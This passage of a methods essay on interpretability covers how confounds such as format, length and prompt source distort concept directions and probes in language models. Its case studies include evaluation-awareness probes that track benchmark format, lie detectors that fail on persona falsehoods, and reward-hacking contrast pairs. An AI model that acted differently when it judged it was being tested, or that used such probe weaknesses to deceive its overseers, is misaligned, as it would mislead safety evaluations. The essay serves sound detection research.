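$$\text{good} - \text{neutral} = o + g, \qquad \text{bad} - \text{neutral} = o - g, \qquad \text{good} - \text{bad} = 2g.$$

Only the contrast between good and bad news removes $o$. A researcher who wants a direction for receiving good news might prefer $o + g$, but calling it "valence" would be a mistake. The model also may not treat good and bad news symmetrically. In Venkatesh's experiments, good news affected the output most through layers 53 to 66% of the way up the model, and bad news through layers 14 to 27% of the way up.

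Scherbakov and colleagues define each direction by a concept and its antagonist together. One of their 1,036 pairs sets genuine goal pursuit against reward hacking, which means exploiting how success is measured without doing the task. The story-writing model receives a one-sentence description of the contrast as one between solving a problem and appearing to solve it. If the antagonist had been giving up, the same concept would have produced a direction closer to persistence. Replacing an antagonist $B$ with an antagonist $C$ changes the difference of means by $\mu_B - \mu_C$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation for each antagonist's texts.

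The choice of source word can change the vector substantially. For targets such as "bank", Wang and colleagues built a separate vector against each of five source words, including "treasury" and "lender". The cosines between vectors for the same target were only about 0.3 to 0.4, whereas they would be 0.5 if the target and the sources had unrelated vectors of equal length. Some of the disagreement may come from the target's clues, which also changed with the source word, but the vectors also behaved differently. The one built against "treasury" reliably turned "treasury" into "bank", but with the same vector, prompts that normally lead to "lender" produced other related words.

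A researcher may also get a different kind of opposite from the one requested. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) uses Rosetta Concept Pairs, a collection of paired model-written passages in which one expresses a concept and the other should lack it. For moral valence, the second passage should have been morally neutral, but the models wrote morally bad ones. The resulting direction separates good from bad, not moral from neutral. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), a companion paper, notes that such pairs still give a stable direction with a causal effect on the model, and that a probe separates them perfectly. The fault was discovered only when people rated the pairs.

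### Manipulation checks

Psychologists use manipulation checks to find faults like this one. To study whether anxiety impairs memory, a psychologist might tell half the participants that they will soon have to give a speech. Before interpreting the memory scores, the psychologist asks everyone how anxious they feel. If the two groups give the same ratings, the announcement didn't create the intended difference, and the psychologist can learn little about anxiety from the memory scores. A careful psychologist also asks about anger and tiredness, in case the announcement changed those instead. For a prompt set, the same kind of check can use human raters, model judges or the responses of the model under study.

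Human ratings take time, so they usually cover a sample. Henry reports that 31 people gave 540 ratings to 180 Rosetta pairs, about ten per concept, and 119 of the pairs (66%) passed. Fourteen of the 17 concepts had approval rates of at least 76%, but the rates were about 63% for causation and deception and 45% for moral valence. None of the ten moral valence pairs had enough approving raters to count as clean.

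The ratings need checking as well. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, each annotator judged 100 sentence pairs per task: 80 that had passed an automatic filter, 10 that had failed it and 10 deliberate mismatches. The mismatches show whether the annotator is paying attention, and the pairs that failed show whether the filter discards good ones.

Attentive raters can still confuse two concepts. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), five people rated 73 responses. They barely distinguished refusing a request from not flattering the user, whereas four model judges from three laboratories separated the two. The five raters weren't an independent panel and knew the study's hypotheses, so this is weak evidence that people in general merge the two concepts. Still, when people and model judges disagree,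 the human ratings may be wrong.

A model judge can rate every prompt for the target concept and, in separate questions, for each suspected confound. The groups should differ on the target and match on the confounds. Ideally, the researcher blinds the judge by removing the group labels and shuffling the prompts. Zeng and colleagues blinded the judge of their steered outputs by showing it a steered and an unsteered output in random order.

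Researchers usually validate a judge by its agreement with people, but high agreement can be weak evidence when the attribute is rare. *Pander Score* (2026) describes a judge that screens prompts for new evidence, which is a confound in a study of sycophancy because it gives the model a good reason to change its answer. The judge and the human raters agreed on 92% of 77 items, but all of that agreement came from 71 items that neither flagged. The judge flagged one item and the raters flagged five others. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), is about −0.02. The raters also found the task confusing, so the comparison is almost no evidence of how well the judge works.

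Another check is whether the model responds to the prompts as expected. Venkatesh scored how much more likely the next word was to be a word like "congratulations" or "wonderful" than one like "sorry" or "noted". Good news should raise this score above that of the neutral prompt, and bad news should lower it. The score moved in the expected direction for 79 to 95% of prompts, depending on the model and the condition. The good-news and bad-news prompts for the same item both moved it as expected for 69%, 80% and 85% of items in the three models.

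The chance level for those rates is 25%, not the 50% Venkatesh uses, because two random signs would both be right a quarter of the time. The rates are also very close to the product of the separate accuracies (0.79 × 0.88 = 0.70 for Llama-3.2-1B), so counting the joint successes adds little. A model that reacted only to the topic would never get both signs right, so the results do show that the models respond to more than the topic. But the results would look the same if the models were responding only to words such as "accepted" and "rejected".

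### Filtering out bad texts

Researchers can also run a manipulation check on each text and discard those that fail. In Wu and Henriksson's study, GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer out of 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they kept answers that scored at least 50 on both. They took this rule from Chen and colleagues (2025), whose method for extracting persona vectors they follow. For answers written under the opposite instruction, the check has to keep those with low trait scores, because a polite answer should score low on impoliteness.

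This removes answers in which the model didn't follow its instruction, but it doesn't balance the groups in any other way, and it can create a confound. Suppose the humorous and serious answers start out equally long on average, but the judge tends to rate longer answers as funnier. The filter will then discard more of the short humorous answers, and the remaining humorous answers will be longer on average than the serious ones. The groups are therefore worth comparing again after filtering.

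Fourteen models from five companies wrote the passages in Rosetta Concept Pairs, with about 12 contributing to a typical topic. A pair stayed in the collection only if every contributing model agreed on which passage had the concept. Henry uses 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, except exfiltration (sending data somewhere without permission), which has 249. The two passages in a pair are meant to share a topic and a level of formality, and each is about 150 to 350 tokens long.

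Two serious faults remained even though the models agreed unanimously. In the moral valence pairs, all the models could correctly agree that one passage was morally good without checking whether the other was neutral. In the exfiltration pairs, about 72% of the labels were originally reversed. If every correctly labeled pair contributes $a$ to the difference of means, a set with 72% reversed gives $0.28a - 0.72a = -0.44a$, so the direction points backwards and is less than half as long as it should be. A person reading a handful of these pairs would probably have noticed.

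Wang and colleagues discard far more than they keep. For each pair of words, GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of clue lists, of which about 130 survived. Their rules reject a pair of lists if

- a clue is one of the two answers or a variant of it, which gives the answer away;
- a clue is a near-synonym of an answer;
- a clue is a placeholder such as "thing" or "place", which suggests neither answer;
- the two lists differ in length by more than two tokens.

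The synonym rule rejects only clues that have exactly the same meaning as an answer in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. It rejects a clue if its path similarity to an answer is above 0.7. Path similarity is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of links between two meanings, so identical meanings score 1 and meanings one link apart score only 0.5. Wang and colleagues turned the rule off when they moved from nouns to behaviours because it removed legitimate clues, such as "truthful" for "honest". Whether such a word is a leak or part of the concept depends on what the direction is meant to represent.

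A second call to GPT-4o then checks, among other things, that both lists belong to the same subject area and that the shared clues fit both answers. Another filter removes near-duplicates so they don't count as independent examples.

The remaining filter trains a probe on activations to tell the two groups of lists apart, and drops both groups if the probe's AUROC is below 0.70. This removes contrasts that barely show up in the activations, but it can't detect confounds. A confound makes the groups easier to separate, so a confounded set is more likely to pass.

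### When an edit goes wrong

A researcher can also write down in advance what each edit should change and what it should leave alone. Baek and colleagues did this for a measure of how people phrase requests for advice. They had analysed 16,447 prompts from public chat logs and reduced the variation in phrasing to six factors, each named after the features that contributed most to it. To test the names, they had a model edit real prompts in eight ways, giving 180 minimal pairs. They scored features of the text and did not read activations, so the study doesn't validate any concept direction, but it documents two ways an edit can fail.

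Baek and colleagues set three criteria for each edit before any edited prompt existed. The intended factor had to move in the predicted direction, no other factor could move further than it did, and movement in the other factors had to stay below a set limit. The model that wrote the edits received only plain descriptions of what to change, not the factors or the predictions. The edits met 20 of the 24 criteria.

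In one failed test, the model added short requirements to prompts to make them denser, but the density score barely changed. Density is the number of requests per token, and the edit added about 2 requests and 10 tokens on average. A prompt with 4 requests in 20 tokens, for example, would become one with 6 in 30, and its density would still be 0.2. Baek and colleagues call the test invalid because the edit never changed density much. Counting requests and tokens in a few edited prompts before running the test would have revealed the problem.

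They later registered two better edits. Padding a prompt with filler lowered its density by 2.12 standard deviations, and saying the same thing in fewer words raised it by 0.93. The filler lowered self-disclosure by only 0.11, which shows that the measure can distinguish the two attributes. The edit that added personal background didn't show this because it moved both scores by about the same amount.

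The other failure was more informative because it showed that a factor had been misnamed. Baek and colleagues had named the factor for soft or unsettled requirements and predicted that hedging everything in a prompt would raise its score, but the score fell by 0.79. Separate measurements showed that the edit had worked, since the prompts had become less specific and contained fewer firm requirements. Making every requirement precise also lowered the score, which wouldn't happen if the factor measured softness. They now think the factor measures the mixture of precise and vague requirements within a prompt, but they haven't tested this with a new edit.

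Without the separate measurements, these two failures would have been hard to tell apart. Concept directions have the same problem. If editing a text to make it more deceptive doesn't raise its deception score, either the direction is wrong or the edit didn't make the text more deceptive, and we can only tell which by checking the text.

Scores also vary between runs on the same prompts. Baek and colleagues tagged 180 prompts twice with the same model at temperature 0, which is meant to make its output repeatable, and the factor scores still moved by 0.03 to 0.14 standard deviations on average. A small shift in a confound after an edit may therefore just be noise.

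### A classifier that sees only the text

Judges and pre-registered criteria work only for confounds that someone has thought of. A classifier trained on the text alone can find others. The researcher converts each text into a bag of words, which is a count of how often each word occurs, and trains a logistic regression to predict which group the text came from. The researcher then measures its AUROC on held-out texts, and also trains a second classifier on text length alone.

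Both texts in a pair must be in the same set, either training or test. If the honest Eiffel Tower text is in the training set and the deceptive one in the test set, the classifier may learn to associate "Eiffel" with honesty and misclassify the deceptive text. This can push the AUROC below 0.5 and hide a real difference between the groups. The same mistake can distort probe results. Henry reran a comparison of probes after finding that the split had separated some pairs.

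The classifier's input should also include all the text given to the model. In the Eiffel Tower pair, the statement is the same in both texts, so a classifier given only the statement scores 0.5. The activations at the statement's tokens can still differ because the model has already processed the instruction. A classifier that is also given the instruction will separate the groups perfectly.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no consistent difference in length or in how often individual words occur. The groups can still differ in word order, or in combinations of words that a simple classifier misses. The AUROC is also unreliable when the test set is small. With 20 independent texts in each group, chance gives it a standard deviation of about 0.09, so there is only weak evidence that the groups differ at a score of 0.6, or that they match at 0.5.

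If a prompt's words or length predict its group with a high AUROC, the direction could reflect those features, but this doesn't show that it does. Baek and colleagues tested models on low-density prompts, which contain a lot of text but few actual requests. The models gave a direct answer to 19% of these prompts, compared with 67% of baseline prompts. Token count alone identified the low-density prompts with an AUROC of 0.874, so the models might have been responding to length. But length didn't explain the difference, which remained when Baek and colleagues compared prompts of similar length. Among prompts of 3 to 14 tokens, the rates were 25% and 73%.

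In the same analysis, the number of requests per token identified the low-density prompts with an AUROC of 0.986. Baek and colleagues point out that this is close to true by definition, since the group is defined largely by low density. The same issue arises with concepts that are expressed through particular words. A bag-of-words classifier will separate happy texts from sad ones almost perfectly if the happy texts contain "happy" and the sad ones "sad", and polite texts from rude ones if only the polite ones contain "please". Using such words is partly what makes a text happy or polite, so it would be a mistake to reject every prompt set on which the classifier does well.

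The classifier's weights show which words it relies on. If the largest weights for politeness are on "please" and "thanks", the classifier is using words that normally express politeness. If they are on "regarding" and "furthermore", the polite texts are probably also more formal, and the researcher should rewrite them. Even in the first case, a direction could respond to the word "please" without representing politeness. Texts like "Please get lost", which contains the word but isn't polite, can distinguish the two.

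The text-only score is also a baseline for a probe trained on the activations. If a bag-of-words classifier scores 0.97 on held-out texts and the probe scores 0.98, the probe's score is almost no evidence that the model represents more than the words. The rule for Liars' Bench that looked only for denials of knowledge was such a baseline, and it did far better than the probe it was compared with.

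### What judges miss

A judge reports what a reader notices in a text. Models may also encode features that readers ignore, such as how a word splits into tokens or the position of the last token. Ratings of politeness or honesty won't reveal differences in these features between the prompt sets.

A model judge may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the texts. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the clue lists, checked them, wrote the prompts for the steering tests and scored the results. Human labels for 200 items agreed well with its scores (0.87), but that validates only the scoring. Using several generators doesn't fully solve the problem. All 14 Rosetta generators are language models, and Henry acknowledges that the directions could reflect how such models write about a concept instead of the concept itself. Henry proposes repeating the analysis with pairs written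 by people, but hasn't yet done so.

Judges can also miss differences that their questions don't cover. Given Venkatesh's prompts about the acceptance and the email, a judge could correctly report that both are about a PhD application and that only one is good news. Those answers wouldn't reveal that only one of the programmes is a "dream".

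## Experiments that separate the concept from a suspected confound

To test whether a concept direction responds to a suspected confound, such as length or format, a researcher can write texts in which the concept and the confound occur separately, and see which one changes the score. Checks on the text alone can only show that the two groups of prompts differ in length or format.

### The crossed design

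A crossed design contains every combination of concept and confound. Take evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it. Developers care about this because a model that behaves better under test than in use would make safety results misleading. Researchers usually look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions, which come from standard test sets, from ordinary chat messages. Many benchmark questions have lettered options and chat messages rarely do, so the probe could succeed by detecting the format alone. Crossing context with format gives four kinds of prompt:

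| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Exam question | User's request rewritten as an exam question |
| Conversational format | Test item worded like a chat message | Ordinary chat message |

The usual training data fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Context and format agree there, so a probe that detects either one classifies every prompt correctly. They conflict in the other two cells. A probe for context would group the rewritten request with ordinary chat, while a probe for format would group it with the exam questions.

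With all four cells, the researcher can measure how far each factor moves the score. Let $m$ be the mean score in a cell, with $E$ or $D$ for evaluation or deployment and $B$ or $C$ for benchmark or conversational format. Then

$$\text{effect of context} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{EB} - m_{DB}) + (m_{EC} - m_{DC})\right],$$

$$\text{effect of format} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{EB} - m_{EC}) + (m_{DB} - m_{DC})\right].$$

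Each difference compares prompts that have the same value of the other factor. If the two differences in the first formula are far apart, context affects the score differently in the two formats, and the average doesn't describe the effect in either one.

Some studies test a direction only on conflict cases. If the direction mostly follows the confound, its AUROC on these cases is near 0, which is easy to notice. A high AUROC is less informative because the confound may still move the score almost as far as the concept does, as in the toy model of deception and formality.

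### Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built these four cells and tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The exam questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The ordinary chat messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. For the conversational test items, Devbunova took the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations. For the rewritten requests, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, turned ShareGPT messages into multiple-choice questions or word problems. Messages that suited neither form were left out.

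The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages. To stop the probe from using length, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chat messages from each band. This gave 1,076 prompts in each group. Devbunova did not match the conflict cases for length. The rewritten requests were slightly longer than the other prompts, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

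Devbunova then trained logistic regressions on the last token's activation. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24, and the results at other layers were similar.

| Cells used in training | Exam questions | MuTual lines | Chat messages | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual two | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

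The usual probe scores very well on exam questions and chat messages, the prompts it was trained on, but it is wrong on nearly all the conflict cases. If we use these percentages instead of mean scores in the two formulas, format changes the result by about 97 percentage points and context changes it by about 2.

Exam questions are also more formal than chat, so a separate control tested whether the probe was responding to tone. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in a formal, impersonal style but kept them as free-form requests. The probe classified almost none of the rewritten messages as evaluation, so it seems to depend on the layout of a benchmark question, not on formal language.

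The rewriting also introduced a confound that worked in the opposite direction. In some of the rewritten questions, DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an "Answer:" field that would be blank in a real benchmark question. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, compared with 94 to 95% afterwards. The results from the first version therefore understated how much the probe relied on format.

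### What the repaired probe may have learned

Training the probe on all four cells appears to fix the problem. The effect of format drops to about 3 points, and the effect of context rises to about 96. Devbunova takes this as evidence that the probe can learn the concept once format no longer predicts the label.

However, the source of the prompts still predicts the label perfectly. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, either directly or through a rewrite, and no evaluation prompt does. The test set is a held-out fifth of the same data, so it has the same flaw. A probe could get these results just by distinguishing DeepSeek's rewrites from real benchmark questions, and MuTual's lines from ShareGPT's messages. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe could easily do both at once.

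The probe's perfect score on the MuTual lines makes a confound more likely, because it means the probe labeled every line as evaluation. A full MuTual item tests whether a model can tell what follows from a dialogue, but Devbunova used only the dialogue's first line and describes the result as an approximation of the original task. An opening remark contains almost no sign that anyone is testing the model, so the probe is probably using something else, such as the lines' shorter length or the style of scripted dialogue.

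The same problem makes one of the usual probe's failures less serious. It classified none of the MuTual lines as evaluation, but a good detector of evaluation might not either. The 94.5% on rewritten requests is stronger evidence against the probe, though someone could object that a model would be right to suspect a test when a request is rewritten as an exam question. Format is partly evidence of evaluation, much as "please" is partly what makes a text polite.

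Devbunova also tested both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as evaluation. This counts against the repaired probe, particularly since Nguyen and colleagues earlier reported that their probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks. The result isn't decisive, because a harmful request on its own may contain no cue that it is part of a test.

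Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused the four cells with many open models. They first asked the models to judge whether each prompt came from an evaluation. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, no better than guessing, although it had reached 0.644 on ordinary transcripts. It gave the right answer for over 90% of the exam questions and almost none of the rewritten requests, so its own judgements followed format too.

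A model might still represent a distinction that it can't report. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on other prompts for ten Gemma models and tested them on the four cells. At the best layer for each model, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers inflates these figures, and the average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. The models are different from Devbunova's, so the comparison is indirect, but probes not trained on these four sources detected at most a modest signal. Nayan and colleagues accept that training on all four cells recovers a real signal of context, but their results suggest to me that much of the repaired probe's accuracy comes from recognising the source.

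Holding out whole sources would be a stronger test. A researcher could train on MMLU and ShareGPT prompts in both formats, then test on another benchmark and another collection of chats. Writing all four versions of each prompt from the same question would be better still, because every cell would then have the same source. However, the researcher would have to add a cue to the text that it is an evaluation, and different cues may give different directions.

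### Lie detectors and false personas

Lie detectors often have a similar flaw, because their training data pairs lies with instructions to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes, and a chat-adapted version of one, on false statements that models made in character. Three models each played 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each persona answered about 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. A conspiracy theorist persona, for example, was asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The same models then answered every question as an ordinary assistant. After human review, 1,486 questions remained, each with a true and a false answer from every model, for a total of 8,916 responses.

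The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the answer agrees with the persona. One could reasonably reject this definition, because an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying, and a probe that followed the character's beliefs would not obviously be wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues defend it on safety grounds, since a user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. Under either definition, their results show whether a probe follows the persona's beliefs or the assistant's.

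In the original responses, the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the ordinary one. The researchers therefore placed both answers under the persona prompt, as if the conspiracy theorist had also said that the Moon landing was real, so that a probe could no longer tell true answers from false ones by detecting the prompt.

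This change also puts truth in conflict with likelihood and instruction-following, because a true answer is now unlikely for the persona and breaks the instruction to play it. To find out which attributes matter, von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller datasets of cases where the attributes conflict.

The likelihood dataset, with 100 true and 100 false answers, uses a quiz in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. After 16 rounds, most of which the assistant answered falsely, the model assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every pair. The persona-belief dataset is the same size. In one item, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. Unlike the flat-earther's prompt, this one separates holding a belief from being told to express it.

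The third dataset separates truth from instruction compliance, with 200 true answers that break the instruction and 200 false answers that follow it. In one item, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and a false answer, 11, appears in square brackets. Other items require round brackets, so a probe can't pass or fail just by detecting bracket shape.

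The table gives AUROCs for six of the ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A high AUROC means the probe ranks true answers as more honest.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
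| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the top row, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, was trained on pairs like the Eiffel Tower example. Its score falls from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers share a persona prompt. Cundy and Gleave's probe, in the third row, was trained on honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts, and its score hardly changes. We would expect this pattern if many probes were relying on the prompt.

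The instruction probe also shows how a confound can mislead a researcher who is choosing a layer. Von Klinski and colleagues normally chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data, which would have been layer 4 for this probe. Presumably the two instructions are already easy to distinguish there. But the layer-4 probe performs near chance on lies, with an AUROC of 0.472 under the shared persona and between 0.49 and 0.55 on the three conflict datasets. The researchers instead chose layer 22, using a separate set of role-play lies.

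Probes might fail the shared-persona test because its text is unnatural. The model would not normally give the true answer in character, and a probe might fail on any reply the model wouldn't have produced. The researchers tested this by placing both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991, and the instruction probe's rose from 0.438 to 0.819. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better than under the shared persona, so unnatural text can't fully explain the failures there. The assistant prompt is a useful control but a poor test of whether a probe detects lies, because the true answer is also the more likely and more compliant one.

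### How much the compliance test explains

On the compliance dataset, every earlier probe except one scored below 0.5 on Llama. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranks the original responses backwards (0.196). It comes from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and its developers had reversed its direction because that worked better in their own tests. Reversing it again would raise its score on the original responses to 0.804 but lower its compliance score to 0.044, so it has the same problem as the others.

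von Klinski and colleagues suggest that likelihood and compliance help to explain why probes fail under the shared persona. The individual scores fit this only loosely. The two earlier probes that did best under the shared persona, at 0.901 and 0.885, scored 0.032 and 0.105 on compliance. Using the wrong brackets is a narrow kind of disobedience, and a model may not represent it in the same way as breaking character.

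The results also depend on the model. Cundy and Gleave's training data gave a compliance score of 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B. A researcher can't tell from the data alone which confound a probe will pick up, and can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another.

The new probe gives better evidence that the confounds matter. Its training data combines true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols with questions in which obedience requires a false answer. In one, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the disobedient "Yes" is labelled honest. The models put over 99% of the probability on the obedient answer, so the true answer in these examples is unlikely as well as disobedient.

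The conflict cases make up a third of the training data. In the other two thirds, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement also complies with the request. Because truth and compliance agree in most of the data, a difference of means would keep part of the compliance direction. A logistic regression can drop that part, because any weight on compliance causes errors on the conflict cases. There must be enough conflict cases to affect the fit, but they don't have to make up exactly half of the data.

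The probe's success on likelihood and compliance is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, because its training data contained the same conflicts between these attributes and truth. The persona results are more impressive because the training data had no personas of this kind and no free-form answers to questions. But truth also conflicts with likelihood and compliance under the shared persona. The test therefore shows that the repair carries over to a new setting, but it doesn't show that the probe ignores attributes it was never trained against.

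The cleanest comparison changes only the training examples. On Llama, adding the forced answers to the training set of the probe in the fourth row, with no new topics, raised the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. On Gemma 4, the shared-persona gap was far larger, from 0.215 for the older probe to 0.988 for the new one, but the new probe was also trained on questions about chemical symbols. Adding that topic made almost no difference on Llama.

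The new probe is still weak in some cases, mostly with fictional personas. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, its shared-persona score was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models learn so much about such fictional worlds in training that fictional and real facts become entangled.

### A probe that passed all three tests

On Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the likelihood and persona belief conflict datasets and 0.990 on the compliance conflict dataset. It also separated the original persona responses perfectly, but it scored only 0.171 under the shared persona. The three conflict datasets alone would not have revealed this failure.

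von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain to be found. One candidate is the way this probe works. It adds the question "Did you lie?" after the answer and reads the activation at the model's reply, which the model may give in character. A committed conspiracy theorist who has just said that the Moon landing was real might well confess to lying. The Nora dataset could miss this because its prompt explicitly allows her to disagree with her private belief. Asking the follow-up question outside the persona prompt would test the idea, which is only a guess.

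Low scores on these tests can also be misleading. On Gemma 4, a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues, built from one pair of answers to "Are you a helpful AI?", scored 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief, but 0.916 under the shared persona. The likelihood and persona-belief datasets consist of short questions about arithmetic and numbers, and a probe may respond differently to a confound in those questions than in a sentence about astrology or cholera.

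A conflict dataset tests one version of one confound. If a probe fails on it, the probe's score must depend on something other than truth. Passing is less conclusive, because the same attribute may have a larger effect in other texts.

### Balancing the data or projecting the confound out

A researcher can repair a direction by adding conflict cases to the data. They can also keep the data as it is and project the confound out of the vector, as in the toy model, by removing the vector's component along the confound direction.

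In the topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues, projection raised the skewed vector's steering score from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 from averaging with the natural mix of topics.

The skewed vector's overlap with the topic direction helps explain why it steered so poorly. Its cosine with that direction was 0.849, so the part at right angles to it was only about 0.53 times the vector's full length. At a given steering strength, the vector therefore shifted activations toward the target concept at most about half as far as it could have. Increasing the strength would increase this shift, but it would also increase the shift along the topic direction.

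The experiment favours projection in some ways. Xenos and colleagues found their five topics by clustering activations, so topic was bound to be prominent, and they knew which topic they had over-represented. Their comparison set kept the natural mix of topics rather than a balanced one, so the experiment doesn't show how projection compares with proper balancing. With only ten concepts, the small difference between 0.583 and 0.565 may be noise, but the drop to 0.306 is much too large to easily dismiss as noise.

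On the skewed data, the label-free method kept 88% of the score it had with the natural mix, and its vector was almost orthogonal to the topic direction (cosine 0.071). In a separate test on 20 target concepts, comparing each target with 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit. Performance was best with 20 other concepts and declined with 50.

Projection has an advantage over balancing when every deceptive text is formal. It still works if the researcher can estimate the formality vector $b$ from other texts, whereas balancing needs texts in all four cells. In the toy model, projecting out $b$ also removes the part of the deception vector $a$ that lies along $b$, which balancing leaves in place.

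But a bad estimate of $b$ can make the direction underrate formal texts instead of overrating them. Suppose that 90% of the texts are either formal and deceptive or informal and honest, and that $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal. The researcher estimates formality from these same texts by subtracting the informal average from the formal one. Most of the formal texts are also deceptive, so the estimate is $b + 0.8a$. After the researcher projects this out of $a + 0.8b$, making a text formal lowers its score by 0.8 times as much as making it deceptive raises it. Estimating formality from honest texts only would avoid this.

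Projection can also remove too little or too much. Benchmark format includes lettered options, headings and the structure of word problems, which may each have their own direction. Removing one direction leaves the others, whereas balanced data cancel all of them from the mean. Projection can remove too much when the concept is itself close to a topic. AxBench, the source of the ten concepts, includes concepts such as words related to fishing and phrases about dog training, and removing topic perfectly would probably leave little of these.

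Balancing instead reduces the effective sample size. Suppose formality and deception agree in 90% of 1,000 texts, with 450 texts in each of the two matching cells and 50 in each of the other two. A researcher can cancel out formality by weighting the four cells equally, but the small cells make the estimate noisier. If the noise per text is the same in every cell, the estimate is only as precise as one from 360 evenly divided texts. Writing more conflict cases would fix this, but new texts from a different source can introduce a new confound, as the MuTual lines did.

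If a researcher can fill all four cells from the same source, the balanced set gives clean estimates of both $a$ and $b$. The researcher can then project $b$ out of a direction meant for reading and check the result on conflict cases not used in either estimate.

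## Experiments that edit one attribute at a time

A crossed design compares different texts, which can differ in unintended ways, as the MuTual lines did. A counterfactual edit instead rewrites a text to change only one attribute. Each text is compared with its own rewrite, so topic, style and source stay the same unless the edit disturbs them. To test a finished direction, a researcher edits only the suspected confound and measures how much the score changes.

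### One review and two opinions

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of edited restaurant reviews. One example starts with "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing only the opinion of the food gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." The waiter is equally rude in both, so the two reviews should score the same on a direction that represents only the opinion of the service.

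In an invented example, reviews praising the service score 5 on average and reviews criticising it score 1. If the original review scores 2.8 and the edited one 0.8, the food edit has lowered the "service" score by 2, half the gap of 4 between the two classes. To check that the direction responds to service at all, the researcher can also make the waiter friendly, which should raise the score by about 4.

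Klein averages this over many reviews. With $T$ for the target, $N$ for the confound and $s$ for the score,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{average of } s(x_{N=1}) - s(x_{N=0}) \text{ over edited pairs}}{\text{average } s \text{ when } T=1 \; - \; \text{average } s \text{ when } T=0},$$

where $N=1$ is the value that usually occurs with $T=1$ in the training data. A sensitivity of 0 means that editing the confound has no net effect, and 1 means that it moves the score as far as a change of target class does.

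The gap in the denominator has to come from texts in which $T$ and $N$ are unrelated. In the toy model of deception and formality at $\rho = 0.9$, a formal rewrite adds 1.8 to the score and deception adds 1, so the sensitivity is 1.8. If the gap came from texts with the same 90% correlation, it would include most of the effect of formality and grow to 2.44. The sensitivity would then appear to be 0.74.

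An average shift near zero can also hide large shifts in opposite directions, so Klein reports the average absolute shift too. This is never exactly zero, because any change of wording moves the score a little. Placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the target nor the confound, show how much to expect the score to move from rewording alone.

### Four settings and 70 ways to compute a score

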